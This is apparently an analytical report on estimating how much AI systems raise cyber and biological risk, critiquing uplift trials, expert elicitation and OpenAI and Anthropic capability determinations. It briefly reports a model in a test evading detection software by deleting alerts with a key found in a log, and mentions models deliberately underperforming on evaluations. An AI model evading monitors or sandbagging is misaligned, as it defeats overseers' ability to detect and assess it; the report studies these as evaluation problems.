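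Low effort from participants can make an AI system seem more or less dangerous than it is. If apprentices make little effort on the hacking exercises, the pass mark is too low and the AI system reaches it too early. If analysts make little effort without AI, U comes out too high. Both errors are cautious because they overstate the risk. But if the analysts make little effort *with* AI, U comes out too low, and the developer may release a system that would greatly help someone who tried harder.

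### What volunteers can't show

Participants may well try less hard than an attacker. Most people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff on hourly pay, with no reward for good answers. Hong and colleagues paid a bonus for completing the study, but they didn't allow participants to study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, both of which a determined attacker could do. These restrictions applied equally to both groups, so they don't necessarily bias the comparison, but make it harder to say what either group would have achieved in real life.

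A longer trial might also have given a different result. People in the AI group were further along when the eight weeks ended, and with sixteen weeks some of them might have finished, or the internet group might have caught up. But a longer trial would be more expensive, and its models would be even older by the time it ended.

The age of the models in these studies is already a problem. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial got access to GPT-5 six weeks after the start, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The paper appeared almost six months later. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

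An old trial that found large uplift is still useful, because newer models are unlikely to be much less helpful, but one that found little uplift provides weak reassurance about later models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

### Predicting uplift without a new trial

Vaccaro and colleagues propose one method for applying an experiment's results to more dangerous tasks and another for applying them to newer models. They do not report testing either method.

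To compare tasks, researchers would rate each one on 18 features, such as its complexity, the biology and tools it requires, and how easily others could detect it. A formula turns the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score. The researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and work out how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.

In their worked example, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target is a plan for acquiring biological materials that could be misused. They get a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. These numbers are illustrative and shouldn't reassure anyone. With the same invented coefficients, a proxy with zero similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The standard for validity is also low, since it requires a correlation of only 0.25 between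 uplift on the two tasks. At that level, the proxy accounts for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target.

Better numbers could fix those problems, but the procedure also requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task, so they could validate it only on safe tasks. They would have to assume that the relationship between proxy and target still holds for dangerous tasks. The procedure would make that assumption explicit, which is an improvement on choosing a proxy because it looks similar to the target.

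For newer models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores (BM) with a regression:

U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Researchers would estimate the coefficients, β, from models already tested in human trials. They could then insert a new model's benchmark scores and get a forecast within hours. Developers would run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the forecast exceeded a limit.

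This could in principle be tested now, since it needs no dangerous experiment, but nobody appears to have published a test. There are too few results to fit the regression. One of the longest series in Vaccaro and colleagues' table, for Anthropic's virus-reconstruction task, covers only three models. A regression with three benchmarks would almost always fit three results perfectly, even if the benchmark scores were random numbers.

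Each kind of outcome would also need its own regression. Models from mid-2025 raised novices' scores on written virology questions more than fivefold, but made no detectable difference to how many completed the core sequence in the laboratory. A regression fitted to written plans would miss this gap. To fit one to laboratory results, researchers would need many more trials like Hong and colleagues', each with a different generation of models and enough participants to measure a modest effect.

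## Expert estimates that turn scores into risk

Nobody has records of how often attacks succeed when the attackers' AI system scores, say, 20% or 60% on a hacking benchmark, so researchers who want to turn a score into a probability have to ask experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (hereafter the pilot study), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on a single step of a single attack.

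In their scenario, a cybercrime group gets into an S&P 500 company by sending targeted phishing emails. The group then has to develop and install working malware. In a separate study, professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The researchers chose five hacking tasks from Cybench and asked cybersecurity experts, for each task, how likely the group would be to succeed with a language model's help if that task were the hardest the model could solve.

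The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest task and 330 minutes on the hardest. The experts estimated that early 2025 models raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

The estimates for the harder tasks come from only five people. The researchers invited twenty experts, of whom nine attended the two-hour workshop and seven stayed to the end. The researchers then discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. For each task, the experts had 15 minutes to read the description, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

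### Two groups, two curves

The experts worked in two groups that held separate discussions. The table shows the average of their final answers for the three easier tasks, calculated from the individual estimates that the pilot study published.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the backdoor in a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
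| Exploit a memory flaw in a network program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Get past restrictions on what a Python program accepts | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |

For the next task, which took the fastest team 244 minutes, Group A's average jumped to 58%.

Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that real malware development involves many connected problems, whereas a capture-the-flag (CTF) task isolates one, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. This is a doubt about construct validity, and no score on Cybench could settle it. The pilot study concludes that "building more CTFs won't help" and recommends tests that resemble the real step more closely, such as uplift experiments.

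The split may have been weaker than it looks. One member of Group B started at 75% on the easiest task, then moved to 30% after discussing it with two colleagues who had both said about 25%. In groups of three or four, one persuasive speaker can create what looks like a shared view.

Group A's average also fell from the second task to the third, when it should have risen or stayed the same. A model whose hardest solvable task takes 123 minutes is assumed to solve the 42-minute one too, so it should be at least as useful. Yet two of the three members who answered both questions lowered their estimates. One explained that the longer task was more tedious than creative. That is a sensible point about how much that particular skill would help a criminal, but the question was how much the model would help.

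The experts wanted to know how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or every time. Some felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had raised their estimates slightly.

All the estimates assume that the criminals have full use of the model, because they have either bypassed its safeguards or obtained its weights. Suppose only half of such groups could do this, and a group's chance of success was 40% with the model and 25% without it. The average chance across all groups would then be 32.5%.

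### From one step to yearly damage

The malware step is one factor among several. Written out for a cyberattack, the methodology paper's product of frequency, probability and harm is

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × product of the step probabilities × damage per successful attack

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year. An attempt has three steps: getting in (probability 0.5), installing malware (0.25) and reaching something valuable (0.4). A successful attack does $2 million of damage.

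| | Attempts per year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successful attacks per year | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 200 | 5% | 10 | $20 million |
| AI raises the malware step to 0.35 | 200 | 7% | 14 | $28 million |
| AI also raises attempts per group to 6 | 300 | 7% | 21 | $42 million |

The malware step alone multiplies the damage by 1.4, and the extra attempts multiply it by another 1.5. If the malware step instead rose to the 40 to 65% that the pilot study's experts expected at saturation, and nothing else changed, the damage would be $32 million to $52 million.

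A probability cannot exceed 1, so even if AI made the malware step certain to succeed, the damage could only quadruple. The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the loss have no comparable limit, so disagreements about them can matter much more.

Experts estimate the chance of success at each step for attackers who have succeeded at the step before, so the estimates can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent. Experts can easily forget this condition. Suppose half the gangs are skilled and succeed at each of three steps 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average gang has a 50% chance at every step, and multiplying three such chances gives 12.5%. But 26% of attacks would succeed, because most of the gangs that reach the later steps are skilled. An expert who pictures an average gang at every step will underestimate the risk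 by about half.

### Four answers for every estimate

The methodology paper tightens up the pilot's question. "Can solve" now means that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts also get weeks instead of minutes, and for each factor at each level of AI ability they answer four questions:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
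- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

These questions come from the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. To reduce this tendency, the protocol has them choose a range first and then state how much they trust it. They answer alone, discuss the answers in an online meeting, and then answer alone again. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, lead the discussion and question the experts' reasoning, but the experts don't have to agree.

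The next step is to turn each set of answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities, they use a related curve called PERT, whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert is certain that a gang makes between 2 and 18 attempts a year, and thinks 4 is the most likely number. The mean is (2 + 4 × 4 + 18) ÷ 6, or 6 attempts. This is 50% higher than the expert's best guess because the range extends much further above 4 than below it. If the expert is less than certain of the range, the fitted curve extends beyond it.

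Murray and colleagues link the distributions in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which factors depend on which. The benchmark scores are at the top. Once someone enters a model's scores, each factor takes the distribution that the experts gave for that level of ability. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times is called Monte Carlo sampling. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much the damage would vary from year to year.

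Taking all the estimates in a draw from one expert matters because an expert's estimates are related. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% success rate, and another expects 100 attacks with a 50% success rate. They predict 1 and 50 successful attacks, an average of 25.5. Averaging each factor first would give 55 attacks with a 30% success rate, or 16.5 successful attacks, because it separates each expert's attack count from that expert's success rate.

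The estimates also need a baseline without AI. To set it, the SaferAI team used statistics, case studies and reports from security companies, and had a specialist review each model. Good data are scarce because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. In the methodology paper's example, the notes beside several estimates end with a warning that the source material is weak.

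To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a reviewer. He objected to all three. For instance, they had raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. They conclude that the process works, at least for cyber risk. But they tested only one reviewer and had warned him that some values might be false, and two of the three changes were very large. The result suggests that review can catch gross errors, but an estimate that is off by ten points would probably get through.

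### Nine experts and five personas

The SaferAI team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the nine-scenario study. The nine who agreed to take part estimated one scenario, ransomware against a small firm.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This could reflect real uncertainty about how very capable models would affect crime, but some of the pattern would appear anyway because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

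The team also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed with them. Some did, but others hardly adjusted their ranges. The correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a value at a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

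For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by writing profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as each of them. They prompted the model to consider the benchmark task, the abilities the task implied and the range of plausible values, and then check its own answer. Afterward, one human expert reviewed all the results for implausible values.

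Simulated and human experts had both estimated the ransomware scenario, so the team could compare them. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together, so halving the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack would reduce the total to an eighth. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

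The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, as two members of Group A had done. They disagreed less than the human experts did. Their agreement could be justified, but all five were the same language model given different profiles, which is a poor substitute for five people with their own careers.

Murray and colleagues report several checks on the simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates rise with the difficulty of the task, respond sensibly when the attacker or the defences change, and differ by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the team swaps one benchmark for a similar one. They also agree closely with one of two groups of human experts. These results are evidence that the estimates are consistent, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate. Agreement with one human group is a weak test because the two groups disagree with each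 other.

### Seven increases and two odd decreases

With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still for systems that could do every task in both benchmarks. Because the team had kept only scenarios where it expected AI to help, the size and source of the increases are more interesting than the number of scenarios where risk rose.

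No single factor explained the increases in risk. The team attributed a share of each increase to each factor, in proportion to the logarithm of that factor's own increase. In the invented example above, where damage rises from $20 million to $42 million, this attributes about 45% of the rise to the malware step and 55% to the extra attempts. In the real scenarios, the main cause was sometimes the number of attackers, sometimes the chance of success and sometimes the damage per attack, but never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts reasoned that criminals who attack more often need more infrastructure and run a greater risk of arrest.

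The two ransomware scenarios gave no clear sign that AI would let gangs move up to larger victims. The estimated number of gangs attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large firms barely changed. For infrastructure, the estimated number of attackers targeting large facilities rose, but successful attacks increased less there than at small ones.

In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools would cause friction and might mislead skilled attackers. This is possible, but the prompt printed in the methodology paper includes an instruction to account for "real-world friction", including errors that humans have to fix. If the nine-scenario study used similar wording, this rationale may have come from the prompt.

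The SaferAI team identifies a second, purely statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the PERT example, a best guess of 4 attempts with a range from 2 to 18 gives a mean of 6. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but gives a range from 2 to 6, the mean is 4. Estimated attempts would fall by a third even though nobody thinks that AI changes the most likely number.

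The same arithmetic raised the human estimates. In the experts' results for ransomware against a small firm, a minority of very high draws pulled the mean above the middle half of the distribution, so at least three quarters of the draws gave less damage than the "expected" figure. For estimates like these, the whole distribution is more informative than its mean.

### Off the end of the scale

The experts estimated risk for models up to a certain level of ability, and the best models may already be above it. The hardest task in the pilot study took the fastest human team five and a half hours. Four other Cybench tasks took longer, but the researchers left them out because they considered them less relevant to malware.

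Claude Mythos Preview has a perfect record on AISI's longest hacking exercises, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours. This can be compared with the pilot's results only indirectly, and the difficulty measures differ, since the pilot uses the fastest team's time and AISI estimates a typical expert's. Even so, it would be surprising if the leading models of 2026 were still below the top of the pilot's curve. It is less clear whether they have reached the top of BountyBench, because the best systems of October 2025 still failed most of its tasks.

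A model at the top of the scale gets the experts' estimate for saturation, and so does every later model, however much better it is. The estimate is then only a lower bound on what the experts would say about the model. Someone would have to choose harder tasks and ask the experts again, which takes them up to a month of part-time work per scenario. AI progress therefore makes the mapping obsolete, much as it does benchmarks, but the mapping takes more work to replace.

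### Epidemic forecasts that depend on a test

Researchers can also skip the individual steps and ask directly how a test result would change the final probability. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

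Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already five times their baseline.

One reason not to take these estimates literally is that they don't fit together well. The experts also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. This would be far more alarming than a good score on a written test, yet the median estimate was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the test. The difference is small and may be noise, but if the experts had a firm idea of how ability leads to epidemics, one would expect the estimate for the virus scenario to be much higher than the one for the test.

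Later estimates also don't show the predicted jump. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts after August 2025, when o3's result was already several months old. Their definition of disaster was slightly broader, also covering outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, but the median was still 0.3%. The respondents were a different sample, and some may not have heard about o3. Still, the comparison suggests that people are poor at predicting how a result will change their beliefs.

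A median also hides wide disagreement. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

The same survey is a rare check on expert estimates against a measured outcome. Before anyone knew the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, respondents predicted how many novices would complete its core tasks.

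| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the laboratory work best, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence against specialists in general. It is better evidence against relying on specialists alone, and it supports Murray and colleagues' decision to have superforecasters question the experts' reasoning.

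When 65 of the respondents learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median was 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk. Respondents' answers also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, though this doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

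This serves the same purpose as the SaferAI team's mapping, but it starts from a human trial instead of a benchmark. An expert who starts from a trial doesn't have to guess whether a test score translates into practical help for a novice. The expert still has to make hard judgments about whether novices who could do the work would want to, could get the materials, and would cause an epidemic.

The estimates for safeguards may be the most useful result for policy. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the median expert thought that two measures together would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Under the first, AI companies would keep their most capable models' weights private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards. Under the second, companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen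 customers and orders. Together, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline. If the experts are right, a capability score is a poor guide to the size of the risk unless one also knows which safeguards are in place.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Plenty of evidence so far supports Goemans and colleagues' decision against a numerical limit on risk. The top of the pilot's curve comes from only five people, a language model produced the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, and biosecurity forecasts differ by a factor of hundreds.

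One might hope that the estimates are at least cautious, so that a low number would be reassuring. But the simplifications in the SaferAI team's method push in both directions:

| Simplification | Likely effect on the estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|
| Attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system | Too high |
| Defenders don't respond to the new attacks | Too high |
| Routes that nobody listed are assumed never to work | Too low |
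| A better chance of success doesn't attract more attackers | Too low |
| Experts picture an ordinary attack when they estimate damage | Too low |

The last of these problems is fat tails, where a few extreme events cause much of the harm. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $500 million, the average is about $6 million, but an expert who thinks of a typical attack will estimate the average at $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend separate models for extreme cases, but someone would have to estimate how often those cases happen, with even less data.

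If evaluators failed to draw out a model's full ability, or the model underperformed on purpose, its benchmark score would be too low, and the estimates for the many factors linked to that score would start from the wrong level. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure, if added to their risk models, would outweigh every other source of uncertainty. This seems right, and it means that testing the model's abilities more thoroughly might improve the estimates more than refining how experts are questioned.

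Their main argument for using numbers is that they let people find out where they disagree. The pilot study supports this. Groups A and B could both have signed a statement that AI gives criminals "some uplift" without anyone noticing that they meant different things. The disagreement became visible when they gave numbers, and the reasons they gave in discussion showed what caused it.

Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, somebody has to review the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm fits almost any outcome. One of their scenarios implies that once models saturate BountyBench, ransomware attacks that both steal and encrypt data will rise enough for security companies to notice.

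This argument is weaker than it looks because the estimates have wide ranges. Most outcomes would be compatible with a forecast of $10 million to $400 million, for example. Comparing forecasts with real attacks is also difficult when AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time. Murray and colleagues therefore suggest publishing predictions for uplift experiments before the results are known. This is a better test because the results arrive within months and a control group shows what would have happened without AI.

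Regulators would like to go further and compare estimates with a fixed limit. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation took decades to develop methods that could support such a standard. The nine-scenario study advises against using its exact figures for decisions and recommends them only for relative comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. The two camps therefore disagree less about what a regulator should do today than their methods suggest.

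Even relative comparisons need some care. If the simulated experts put the number of attackers 70% too low in one scenario and 20% too low in another, the first scenario would rank below the second even if its true risk were twice as high. Comparisons within a single scenario are safer because many of the same errors affect both sides.

A developer could also run the calculation backwards, starting from the highest acceptable damage. This relies less on the estimates. In the invented example, suppose the limit is $30 million a year. If AI affects only the malware step, that step's chance of success can rise from 25% to 37.5% before the damage reaches the limit. But if AI leads each gang to make six attempts a year instead of four, the damage reaches $30 million even with no improvement in malware. A test of malware skills therefore can't justify releasing the model unless there is also evidence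 about how often the gangs would attack.

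## Developers' published risk determinations

A developer that wants to release a model has to reach a verdict on its risks, even if the risk model is incomplete and the tests are imperfect. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their verdicts in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. Both companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, and their system cards from 2026 show how much judgement it takes to apply them. Even when a model passes every automated test for a dangerous level of capability, the developer may conclude either that it has reached the threshold or that it has not.

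### Three tests for "High"

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

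OpenAI studied past incidents in which attackers did severe harm by either route, and found that every one required the same three skills. It then chose a test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional-level capture-the-flag exercises | At least one success in 12 attempts | About the same as the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex |
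| Automating an attack from start to finish | 15 scenarios on simulated networks | At least one success in 16 attempts | 12 scenarios, up from 8 |
| Working consistently | 34 exercises with real flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | Average success rate over three attempts | 90%, up from 87% |

If severe attacks need all three skills, a model that fails any of the tests is not High. Passing all three doesn't prove that a model is High, because the simulated networks had no realistic defences and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. OpenAI therefore calls strong results on the three tests "necessary but not sufficient". Every earlier model had failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model couldn't do the harm, so it applied the safeguards for High as a precaution.

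This rule is clearer than most, since a reader can see which results would have changed the verdict. But it relies on future attackers needing the same skills as past ones. Consistency mattered to human attackers partly because each attempt took time and risked discovery. An attacker whose AI system can try thousands of targets with little effort might do a lot of damage even if the system is inconsistent.

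The verdict may also have depended on small differences. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test for consistency, the two models were about three successes apart in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The gain on the simulated networks was larger, but that test is a poor measure of consistency. A model that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts at a scenario would still pass that scenario about 81% of the time, because one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass.

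Some of the evidence favoured a lower level. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test by Irregular of long attacks under realistic constraints. Its official result on OpenAI's scenario with active detection software was also a fail. At first it set off so many alerts that the system blocked it, but it then found a key in a badly protected log, used the key to delete the alerts, and finished the attack. OpenAI described this as realistic but unintended and fixed the log, and the model failed from then on. Since real networks also have badly protected logs, the run before the fix seems to be better evidence of what an intruder could do than the official result.

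OpenAI's public statements blurred the difference between showing that a model has a capability and failing to rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'". Treating every system that passes as dangerous can be a sensible precaution, but passing does not prove that a system is dangerous. In the earlier example of 100 imaginary systems, a third of those that passed were not dangerous.

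### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's next level is Critical. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

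OpenAI's determination for GPT-6 Astra changed in less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. On 18 August, it cited "preliminary evidence" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet it.

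The benchmark scores alone could not have justified the last step. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But the model had probably seen some of these flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process.

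OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

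Evidence like this needs far fewer assumptions than a benchmark score. The software was real, so nobody has to argue that a test exercise resembles real software. The flaws were previously unknown, so the model can't have reproduced them from its training data. One success is enough to show that the model has the ability.

Even so, the verdict depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI's experts tested one browser and one operating system. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, including some that involved zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. It is doubtful that Astra meets the first condition by Irregular's standard of "hardened". It is much easier to argue that it does if "hardened" covers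 current commercial software with its normal protections. This looser reading seems more appropriate for a safety threshold, since most potential victims run such software.

Much of the response came before the final verdict. On 7 August, OpenAI was already pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and had extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. A developer that acts on "cannot rule out" doesn't have to wait for proof, but a level no longer distinguishes between new models once none of them can be ruled out of it. Even before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High. By September it had retired two of the three tests for High, the capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench, because they were saturated, only seven months after a model first passed them.

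Risk determinations from different companies are hard to compare because their thresholds differ. On the day OpenAI declared Astra Critical, Anthropic released a model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both versions places the model in the lower of the company's two cyber tiers. The upper tier requires a model to run entire operations alone, with new offensive capabilities and "adaptive persistence". OpenAI's first condition for Critical requires only that a model produce the exploits. Astra could therefore be Critical for OpenAI and still fall in Anthropic's lower tier.

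### Standing in for a world-leading specialist

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. The test for CB-2 is whether a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

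In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on a new biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success".

These two statements are compatible because CB-2 is about replacing an expert, and a model can help a great deal without doing that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 2% chance of success alone, 6% with the model and 20% with a world-leading specialist. The model triples the risk from this team but remains below CB-2. Goemans and colleagues' definition of uplift has a similar gap. Beyond applying the CB-2 definition, Anthropic added filters to the public version to restrict advanced biology research, and it called the risk from new weapons low but higher than for any previous model.

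In July, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 and not CB-2. The September card for Mythos 5.1 explains the reasoning in more detail. The table shows the automated tests and the scores that Anthropic considered notable.

| Test | Threshold it relates to | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks about obtaining a virus | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology troubleshooting with images | CB-1 | 0.22, the expert average | 0.58 |
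| Getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Reached |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Reached |

Mythos 5.1 reached the notable score on both automated tests for CB-2. Anthropic regards these tests as necessary but insufficient, as OpenAI described its three tests for High. OpenAI assigned the higher level when its model passed all three, whereas Anthropic looked for other evidence that could rule out CB-2 and found it in exercises with people.

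In these exercises, experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It went along with weak questions and gave overoptimistic plans until someone challenged it. It also presented guesses as firm estimates and sometimes misreported earlier findings. Anthropic concluded that a model with these weaknesses could not replace a leading specialist.

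The same weaknesses came up in several exercises, which makes the conclusion plausible, but there are reasons to doubt it. Participants generally used an earlier version of the model without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. It saw similar weaknesses in the final version, but says that the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence. If the exercises did exaggerate the weaknesses, they made the model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

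How much the model's errors reduce the risk also depends on the attacker. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. This is reassuring about beginners, who would catch fewer, but the attacker in CB-2 is a well-resourced team that would probably have competent scientists. They would catch many of the errors and miss mainly those that only the specialist they lack would notice.

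One exercise came close to testing the threshold directly. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. They scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The organisers concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

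That sounds a lot like CB-2, although the specialists weren't described as world leaders and the task was defensive. The evidence is weak anyway because there were only five teams. If expertise made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten, so even that result would have proved little about expertise.

Anthropic's written conclusion lists the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 but gives no rating or result that would have put the model above CB-2. An outsider can therefore judge whether the reasons are sensible but can't check whether Anthropic followed a rule.

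Anthropic also treats similar results differently in different fields. In a test of its ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its upper tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. These are good reasons to doubt that the model belongs in that tier, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI's precautionary rule for GPT-5.3-Codex would have put Mythos 5.1 in the upper tier.

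### One kind of test, two pass marks

Anthropic and OpenAI both test biological design with data from Dyno Therapeutics. The model has to predict how well altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble. Anthropic's pass mark is the score of ESM-2, a freely available protein model, and Mythos 5.1 beat it without any labelled examples. OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 labelled examples and set the pass mark at a correlation of 0.600 between the predicted and measured rankings. Astra failed with 0.528. ESM-2 scored 0.288 on OpenAI's version, so Astra would have passed easily under a rule like Anthropic's.

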